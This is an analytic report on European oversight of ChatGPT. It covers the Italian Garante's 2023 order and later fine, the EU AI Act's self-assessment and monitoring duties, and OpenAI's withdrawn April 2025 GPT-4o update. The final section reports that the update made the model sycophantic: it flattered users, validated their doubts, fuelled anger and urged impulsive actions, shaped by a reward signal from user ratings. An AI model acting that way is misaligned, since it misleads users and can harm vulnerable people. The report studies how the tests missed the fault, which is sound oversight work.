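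This kind of evidence suits the narrow question of how a sudden interruption affects people who have only just started to rely on a product. If some programmers in Italy reached ChatGPT through a foreign connection, comparing Italy with its neighbours understates the effect of losing access altogether. Four weeks is also too short to show whether people would have switched to other tools. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may have changed because of the prospect of stricter regulation as well as the loss of ChatGPT. None of these results would apply directly to a block today, because far more people now use ChatGPT and many have built their work around it.

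### What the order could not reach

OpenAI had trained the model before the Garante acted. It told the authority that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Someone who objected in April 2023 could keep their data out of later models. For the existing model, OpenAI said it could sometimes correct a false statement by further training, and could otherwise stop the person's details from appearing in answers. Filtering answers does not remove what the model has learned. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain the model. Either step would have affected users worldwide.

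False statements about people were the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI argued that no language model could be completely accurate and that it had warned users about errors since launch. Following a report by a European task force on ChatGPT, the Garante replied that a warning does not release a company from its duty to keep personal data accurate. In November 2024 the Garante found the problem far from solved and passed it to the Irish authority.

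A regulator can achieve more by acting before a model is trained. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). When Meta went ahead almost a year later, it had improved its notices and objection procedure, and it removed identifying details from the data. Because Meta had not yet used the posts, people could keep theirs out of the model by objecting.

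### The fine of 15 million euros

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It decided on the fine on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December.

OpenAI mainly argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a consumer service. In its view, the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it. It added that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, had received no complaints during the four months and had made no economic gain from the alleged violations.

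The Garante rejected this argument. It reasoned that offering a service is the company's own act, that a free website open to anyone is offered to people in the EU from the first day, and that the duty to protect their data does not depend on whether the product succeeds. It found OpenAI grossly negligent for launching a worldwide service without the minimum measures. The Garante had the better argument on this point. If legal duties began only once a product succeeded, a company would have no legal reason to check it before release, and the products that spread fastest would have the most users by the time anyone checked them.

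The Garante's fine included 9 million euros for the missing legal ground, the poor information and the lack of age checks, which it treated as connected. It added 5.68 million euros for mishandling the information campaign and 320,000 euros for failing to report the leak to it. The Garante justified the campaign penalty, almost 18 times the one for the unreported leak, by the importance of the order OpenAI had disobeyed. The campaign was meant to reach people who had never used ChatGPT and had no other way of learning that OpenAI might hold their data. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

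The total came to about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023, against a legal ceiling of 4% for the more serious violations. The Cross-Border Data Forum article doubts that this was proportionate, because Clearview AI, which critics accused of mass biometric surveillance, was fined 20 million euros, not much more. It still treats the violations as hard to dispute.

### The courts

OpenAI appealed instead of paying half the fine within 60 days, which would have closed the case. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

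Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it has its main office, even for conduct that affects people in several countries. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for this purpose on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante therefore sent Ireland the violations it regarded as continuing and kept those it regarded as complete by that date.

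The court held that the whole case should have moved to the new lead authority. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing violations. The court pointed out that, under the opinion, questions about a change of authority "mainly" concern continuing violations, which does not exclude completed ones. It also objected that the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the merits of each violation to determine which authority could examine them.

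The court did not need to decide OpenAI's nine other objections, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The annulment did not affect the 2023 emergency order, and the court noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases.

The court's full reasons became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). A week later, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court's reasoning on jurisdiction was unpersuasive and left a gap in enforcement for the launch period. The worry is that a company could release a product from outside the EU, attract investigations, and then move them all to one country by opening an office there. Nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI planned this. It set up its Irish company on 24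 March 2023, six days before the emergency order. The Irish authority remains free to pursue the case, but when the Rome court ruled, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's first four months, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

Although its reasoning on urgency was weak, the emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The careful investigation that followed took another 18 months and led to a fine that was later overturned. Because ChatGPT spread within weeks, the power to restrict it quickly mattered much more than the power to punish its maker later.

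### Whether an assessment before release would have caught the faults

Most of the faults were easy to find. OpenAI's terms required parental permission for users under 18, but OpenAI did not check whether they had it. The privacy policy was only in English and gave non-users no information about training. A lawyer comparing the website with the GDPR could have listed these problems in November 2022 without testing the model or observing users. The list would also have included false statements about people, because OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT invented facts, though no assessment could have fixed that problem.

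A review on paper would probably have missed the bug behind the leak, but it could have settled in advance which authorities OpenAI had to notify.

A company that finds a fault may still not correct it. OpenAI and its lawyers began work on an impact assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, 86 days after the launch and 34 days before the order. When the order came on 30 March, ChatGPT still had no age check and no proper notice for non-users. OpenAI maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification. A company that assesses itself also decides disputed questions such as this, and it can record a risk and conclude that it need not act. OpenAI might have done more with a draft written before the launch, when changes were easier to make. Still, it did more in the four weeks after the order than in the five weeks after the draft.

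The GDPR requires an early impact assessment, but companies do not always write one on time. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a fine of 158,000 euros on the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. According to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the company had prepared its assessment late, and the Garante also found problems with its privacy information, protection of minors and age checks.

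### The five facts

| Fact | Italy's order |
|---|---|
| Checks before release | OpenAI could not show that it had settled a legal ground for training on personal data. It drafted its impact assessment after the launch. |
| Harm | A bug exposed users' data. OpenAI trained on people's data without properly telling them, ChatGPT made false statements about people, and children could register without an age check. |
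| Who noticed first | A user reported the leak to OpenAI. Press reports about it led the Garante to investigate the other faults. |
| Time to notice and remedy | OpenAI repaired the leak the same day. The Garante acted on the other faults after 120 days, and OpenAI made the first changes about four weeks later. |
| Cost and what remained | Users in Italy lost ChatGPT for about four weeks. The court annulled the fine, the model kept what it had learned, and the problem of false statements passed to Ireland. |

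## The EU AI Act: self-assessment before release and monitoring after it

The Garante had to judge ChatGPT under a law on personal data. The AI Act covers AI products themselves and requires both checks before release and monitoring afterwards. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed some of the most important ones through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

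### From intended purposes to general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), the Commission conceived it as a product safety law. Such laws typically require a conformity assessment, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The proposal extended this procedure to AI.

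The draft sorted systems by their intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The approach suits a program that scores loan applicants, because the provider knows what the program is for and can test it for that use. It did not suit ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months after the draft and whose users decide what to use it for.

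National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's launch, but ChatGPT's success made the problem urgent. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. The duties in this chapter apply to the model, whatever people use it for, while the duties from the original draft apply to a system, meaning a finished product.

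Lawmakers adopted ideas from both sides of the 2023 debate. Providers of the most advanced models must regularly check for systemic risks, as Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted. Hacker and colleagues wanted the strictest product duties to fall on whoever turns a model into a high-risk system, and the Act does this too.

### The provider's own check

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* cites exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of these purposes.

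A provider can itself take a stand-alone system out of this category by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The strict duties then do not apply, but the provider must record its reasoning before release and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the database entry. The European Disability Forum and 59 other organisations objected in *A call to EU legislators* that registration stops providers from circumventing the Act's core duties. Lawmakers kept registration but shortened the form.

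Serban and colleagues list seven requirements that any other high-risk system has to meet. The provider must run a risk management system, use suitable data for training and testing, prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give clear information to the organisations that will use the system, make human oversight possible, and ensure adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

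For most of the purposes in Annex III, including education, employment, credit and policing, the provider alone checks that it has met them. The rule on the European Commission's *Article 43* page does not provide for an outside body in these areas at all. The procedure is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, an online copy of the legal text, and has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and documents its products, meets the Act's standards.
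2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the seven requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and the way it will monitor it, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system, without needing any authority to approve the result.

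The Annex VI procedure is mainly an examination of documents. The provider tests the system earlier and records the results, so the final check can be no better than those tests. In managing risks, the provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which extends the check beyond the intended purpose, but a risk that nobody could foresee still falls outside it. The procedure is better at catching faults that are visible in documents, like most of those the Garante found in ChatGPT.

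A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This exception gives providers a reason to plan for how a product will change, but also to describe the expected changes as broadly as they can.

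Some providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body. A company that makes biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may assess them itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications. Harmonised standards are technical rules that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If neither exists, or the company applies a standard only in part, a notified body must examine its quality management and documentation.

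AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure set by the law for that product, which often involves a notified body. The Digital Omnibus clarified that adding AI to a product does not in itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they apply harmonised standards, they can still do so, but only if the standards or specifications they apply also cover the AI requirements.

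### The monitoring plan

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release, in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or from other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

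The provider sets all this out in a monitoring plan. Because the plan is part of the technical documentation, it has to exist before release, and the provider examines it during the internal check. This usefully links the two instruments, because the provider has to decide in advance what it will look for. For an exam-scoring program, the provider could state in its plan what error rates it expects for different groups of pupils, how often it will measure them, and how large a difference would lead it to withdraw the program.

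However, Article 72 requires data that let the provider judge whether the system still meets the seven requirements. This duty is narrower than a duty to look for harm. Suppose the exam-scoring program remains accurate and well documented but leads teachers to stop reading their pupils' essays. Article 72 does not clearly oblige the provider to look for that effect, though a conscientious provider might, since the Act's general definition of monitoring covers any experience that calls for corrective action. A separate duty to report serious incidents covers deaths and serious harm to health.

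The Digital Omnibus also changed the rules for monitoring plans. Under the original Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the Commission had to adopt a binding template and a list of required contents by 2 February 2026. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers made this change to give providers the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

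The plan itself remains compulsory, so the change is smaller than it may appear. Its main drawback is that authorities will find it harder to compare plans or show that a vague plan breaks the law. The guidance may also arrive only three months before the first providers need it.

### What applies to ChatGPT

OpenAI does not have to carry out the internal check for ChatGPT or write an Article 72 plan for it, because a general chatbot is not intended for any of the high-risk purposes. It does have to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content so that software can recognise it. It must also comply with the Act's bans, which since 2 December 2026 have included one on AI systems that make sexualised images of people without their consent.

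OpenAI's main duties under the AI Act arise from providing the models behind ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own publicly available product. OpenAI therefore has these duties even if it offers a model only inside ChatGPT.

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, a term that the AI Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a model can fall into this group in two ways. One depends on computing power: the law presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as

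operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^25, just over it.

The European Commission can also designate other models based on criteria such as their measured capabilities and number of users, as it notes in a set of questions and answers. The number of users is a better guide than computing power to how many people a fault will affect. But before release, a developer can calculate computing power and can only guess the number of users, and OpenAI's employees guessed far too low for ChatGPT.

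artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's use. They must record and report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and its computers against attack.

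The article does not specify how much testing is enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail in its chapter on safety and security. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they named OpenAI's o3 as one of the models whose providers have these duties. OpenAI has signed the Code, which is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

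Under the Code, a company writes a framework describing how it will assess systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add as risks grow. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. Within five business days of confirming it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

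Before release, the company has to identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider some risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and look for others itself. Under one recital, companies should take the likely growth in use into account when they identify risks. This addresses a weakness of ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI had not planned for a mass audience.

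Assessment continues after release. The company runs lighter tests at points it set in advance, monitors the model in use, and considers serious incidents. Depending on the results, it has to widen the assessment or repeat the full process. It has to review the framework at least every 12 months.

For a product like ChatGPT, this is the closest the Act comes to combining both instruments. Its main limitation is that it covers only systemic risks. Under the Act, these are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. ChatGPT's false claim about Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, would probably not qualify, since it affected one person and a much weaker model could have made it.

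### One model in two products

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model that also runs in ChatGPT. Employers upload job applications, and the tool ranks them. The table compares the duties for this tool and for ChatGPT once the high-risk rules apply.

| | ChatGPT | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product high-risk? | No, because it has no listed purpose | Yes, because it helps select job applicants |
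| Who assesses the model for systemic risk? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who assesses the finished product before release? | The Act requires no conformity assessment | The software company, under Annex VI |
| What must the provider monitor? | Systemic risks from the model | Whether the tool still meets the seven requirements |
| Where do the data come from? | Mainly OpenAI's own service | Employers and the tool's logs |

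The software company knows what its tool is for, so it can test for the most obvious risk, unfair treatment of some applicants. Imagine that the tool shortlists 20% of men and 18% of women with equally good applications. In a test with 1,000 applications from each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0175,

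or 1.75 percentage points. The true difference of 2 points is barely larger, and a conventional statistical test would detect it only about one time in five. After the tool has handled 100,000 applications, half of them from women, the standard error falls to 0.25 points and the difference is unmistakable. By then about 1,000 women have missed a place on a shortlist.

With about 6,000 applications from each group, the company would have had an 80% chance of finding the bias before release, so a larger test would have been worth running if the company could get the data. Monitoring works better for smaller differences, for small groups of applicants, and for employers whose applicants differ from those in the test, but only if employers report their results to the company.

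OpenAI may also replace the model behind the tool. The software company then has to decide whether the change is a substantial modification, but OpenAI knows far more about what has changed. The Act requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, which strengthens the cooperation that Hacker and colleagues asked for in 2023.

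A recruiter could also paste the applications straight into ChatGPT. The effect on applicants might be the same, but nobody would have checked ChatGPT for this purpose. An employer that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Many employers may not realise this, and an authority would struggle to find out. If OpenAI had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, it would not have to help the employer comply. Helberger and Diakopoulos had warned about such exclusions.

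### The postponement and the objections to it

For now, the recruitment tool's provider has none of these product duties. The table shows when the main parts of the Act apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must also comply |
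| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. Formally, lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. The internal check and the monitoring plan depend on those rules, so in practice they are delayed too.

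In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in the standards describing how providers can comply, the national authorities, and the arrangements for outside assessment. They concluded that keeping the original dates would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason.

This argument is strongest for biometric systems. If there are no harmonised standards or equivalent specifications, providers need a notified body to assess these systems, and with too few notified bodies they might have had no lawful way to release a product. The argument is weaker for recruitment, credit and education, where providers assess their own systems. They would have been unsure how much was enough to comply, but they could have begun with the seven requirements as written.

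In the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil society groups opposed a delay before the Commission had proposed one. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called on lawmakers during the negotiations to preserve the Act's "scope and integrity". Its signatories included organisations representing consumers, doctors and hospitals.

The effects of the delay can last longer than the 16 months lost for stand-alone systems, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without an internal check or monitoring plan. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to release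 new ones before the deadline. Exempting old systems from the internal check but still requiring a monitoring plan would have kept most of the benefit, because monitoring does not depend on what the provider did before release.

### The AI Office's powers

The rules for models are further along. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The Commission can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information.

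The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority to supervise compliance with the AI Act for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including ChatGPT. The office can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system, and appoint independent experts. If a company ignores its orders, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

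A single supervisor avoids the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that undid the Italian fine, but enforcement then depends on how quickly one office acts. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. ChatGPT had been available for four months when the Garante issued its order. The AI Office can act sooner and on its own initiative. But under the AI Act, a national authority cannot restrict ChatGPT by itself, as the Garante did under the GDPR.

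### How good is self-assessment?

The Code depends heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the public frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task cannot fully explain the low scores.

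Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on categories they had already defined, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is a serious gap for late-emerging risk, because a company that looks only for known dangers will leave its users to discover the rest. None of the companies reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

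The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The standard is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger risk management, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The results are therefore weak evidence about the quality of any particular safety test, but better evidence that outsiders cannot use these documents to predict what a company will do or check whether it has kept its promises.

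In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

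Computing power is an example of the problem. A provider calculates for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations, and it avoids considerable work if the model has not. An authority without access to the company's records cannot easily check the calculation.

### Outside verification

A third option is to have an outside assessor check the product or the developer's claims about it. This would help most where a company knows about a fault and has a reason not to fix it. An assessor with the power to refuse approval could, for example, have insisted on an age check for ChatGPT.

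Outside assessors are less useful against risks that nobody has foreseen. They can ask questions the developer did not think of, but before release they have no more experience of real use than the developer has. An independent examiner with 1,000 applications from each group would probably miss the 2-point bias in the recruitment tool, as its developer would.

Verification also takes money and time. Providers pay the assessors' fees, which burden small companies most. Delay matters more for a chatbot than for a machine that stays the same for years. If a full outside assessment took three months and the developer changed its model every month, the certificate would always describe an old version.

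Europe also lacks assessors. An organisation can assess only the types of AI system for which an authority has designated it. The Digital Omnibus is meant to speed up designation by letting assessors apply once under both the AI Act and the law on their usual products. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may check the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

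This shortage helps to keep self-assessment in place. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment, credit and the other areas where providers now check themselves, but it must first consider how well the internal check works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Code of Practice contains a similar concession. It requires independent evaluators to test the most advanced models, but according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it cannot find a qualified one or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The first exemption is understandable, but it weakens the requirement when assessors are scarce.

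A provider that needs a notified body to assess its system can normally choose any qualified one, so a body known for being strict may lose customers. For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires and entrusts the work to notified bodies. This gives them less reason to please the providers they assess, although the providers still pay for the assessments.

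Verifying selected claims would need far fewer people than certifying every product. An authority could check the records of computing power for a model just below the threshold, repeat a sample of the developer's safety tests, or compare the developer's monitoring data with its predictions before release. This comparison would be especially useful for late-emerging risks because it would show whether the developer had looked for problems in real use and acted on what it found. The AI Office already has most of the legal powers it would need. The Digital Omnibus requires adequate resources for the office, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but sets no staffing level.

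## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Developers rarely explain in detail how they decide to release a model. OpenAI did in the spring of 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's checks, but within days users complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly.

Sycophancy is researchers' term for telling users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

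OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. Most of what outsiders know about the decision to release the update comes from these two documents.

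### What the update changed

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI put an existing base model through a new round of training. As with the original ChatGPT, it trained the model on sample answers and then trained it to produce answers that scored well. The score combined several reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. How OpenAI weighted these signals shaped the model's behaviour.

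The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

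Changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the existing signals score a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.08 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.12 after one change and by 0.04 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but it reported that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

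### The checks before release

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so it had a chance to catch the problem before release. The table shows the checks OpenAI described and what it reported about this update.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
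| Expert testers | How the model came across in long hands-on sessions with experienced staff | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Live trial | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and has people try to break the safeguards.

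A model had to pass the main safety tests before release. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used the results mostly to track progress over time. The expert testers, whose sessions the company informally called "vibe checks", could only advise.

OpenAI had good test scores and a favourable live trial, but a few testers were uneasy. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

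The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The testers' complaint was vague and mostly concerned tone and style. If a company let every such complaint stop a release, it would release very little, and live trials exist partly to stop a few employees from imposing their taste on everyone else. But delaying a routine update by a week would have done OpenAI little harm, while a bad update would reach most of its users at once. The company could have spent that week going through conversations together with the testers to find out what bothered them.

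### Why the tests missed it

None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

A basic test for flattery would not have been hard to build. A developer can ask a model the same question twice, with the user favouring opposite answers, and count how often the model sides with the user both times. The developer can also submit the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and compare the verdicts. Tests like these would have missed subtler effects, but the flattery in this update was obvious.

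Rarity hides many other faults, but it played little part here. The live trial probably contained many sycophantic answers, and users' approval of them counted in the update's favour. A larger trial would have made this worse, because the company would have become more certain that users preferred the new model without measuring whether its answers were better for them. If users gave a thumbs-up to 5.0% of the old model's answers and 5.3% of the new one's, the difference would be about three standard errors with 100,000 answers from each model, which is already convincing. With a million from each, it would be nearly ten.

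A thumbs-up records what a user thinks just after reading an answer. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short trial that counts approval cannot detect whether flattery that pleases users on the first day will annoy them by the tenth, or lead them into a bad decision that they regret a month later.

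### Five days in April

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
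| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | First public account |
| Friday 2 May | Second public account |

Users noticed the change without special tools. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and asked when people would get a real explanation of how the model changed from day to day. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted Willison about the story.

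OpenAI was monitoring the release and acted fast, but it has not said whether its own data or the public complaints alerted it first. The same kinds of data (ratings and usage patterns) had looked favourable in the trial shortly before. Complaints in people's own words were probably more useful, because users could describe a problem that OpenAI had not thought to measure.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which was quick because it did not require a different model, and said this removed much of the harm. OpenAI also removed the cause by going back to the earlier version, known as a rollback, which was possible because it had kept that version.

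OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but people had already used it heavily. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If they wrote as often as users did a few months later, they sent about 1.8 billion messages a day, or 3.6 billion over the Saturday and Sunday before the first fix. Some of those messages went to other models, so this is a rough upper limit. OpenAI could not retract the advice ChatGPT had already given, and some of the harm that its agreeable manner did to vulnerable people took months to appear.

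A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the update. OpenAI completed the release and then watched the results for two days. If it had stopped at 5% of users for those two days, about 25 million weekly users would have had the new version, which is still enough people to produce many complaints.

The rollback removed the useful parts of the update along with the harmful one. It also restored a model that OpenAI had released without a specific sycophancy test, so the company could say the old version was more balanced but had no established measure of how much flattery remained.

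### The promised changes

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat faults in behaviour, such as deception, invented facts or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is hard to quantify and live trials look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release;
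- improve its automated tests and live trials;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had already promised in the first account to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities. Most of these promises had no deadline or measure of success, so it is hard to show whether OpenAI has kept them.

OpenAI later built the sycophancy test it had lacked in April. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. This is a real improvement by the company's own measure, but such prompts do not show how common sycophancy is in ordinary conversations, and a remaining rate of several per cent could still affect many people.

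By 2026 OpenAI was testing behaviour much more broadly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, has sections on deceiving users, obeying restrictions, and conversations about mental health with simulated users. It also covers tests by outside organisations, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Its sections on safety, health, invented facts and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) have no separate heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy under another name, but the lack of a separate heading makes it difficult to follow the trend since GPT-5.

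OpenAI has also become more careful about what it concludes from a good result. Six days after publishing that report, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed four further methods alongside fixed tests: monitoring during training, monitoring of use inside the company, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to expose bad behaviour. Simulated deployment replays real conversations, so it could have helped in April 2025, but only if somebody had graded the replies for sycophancy.

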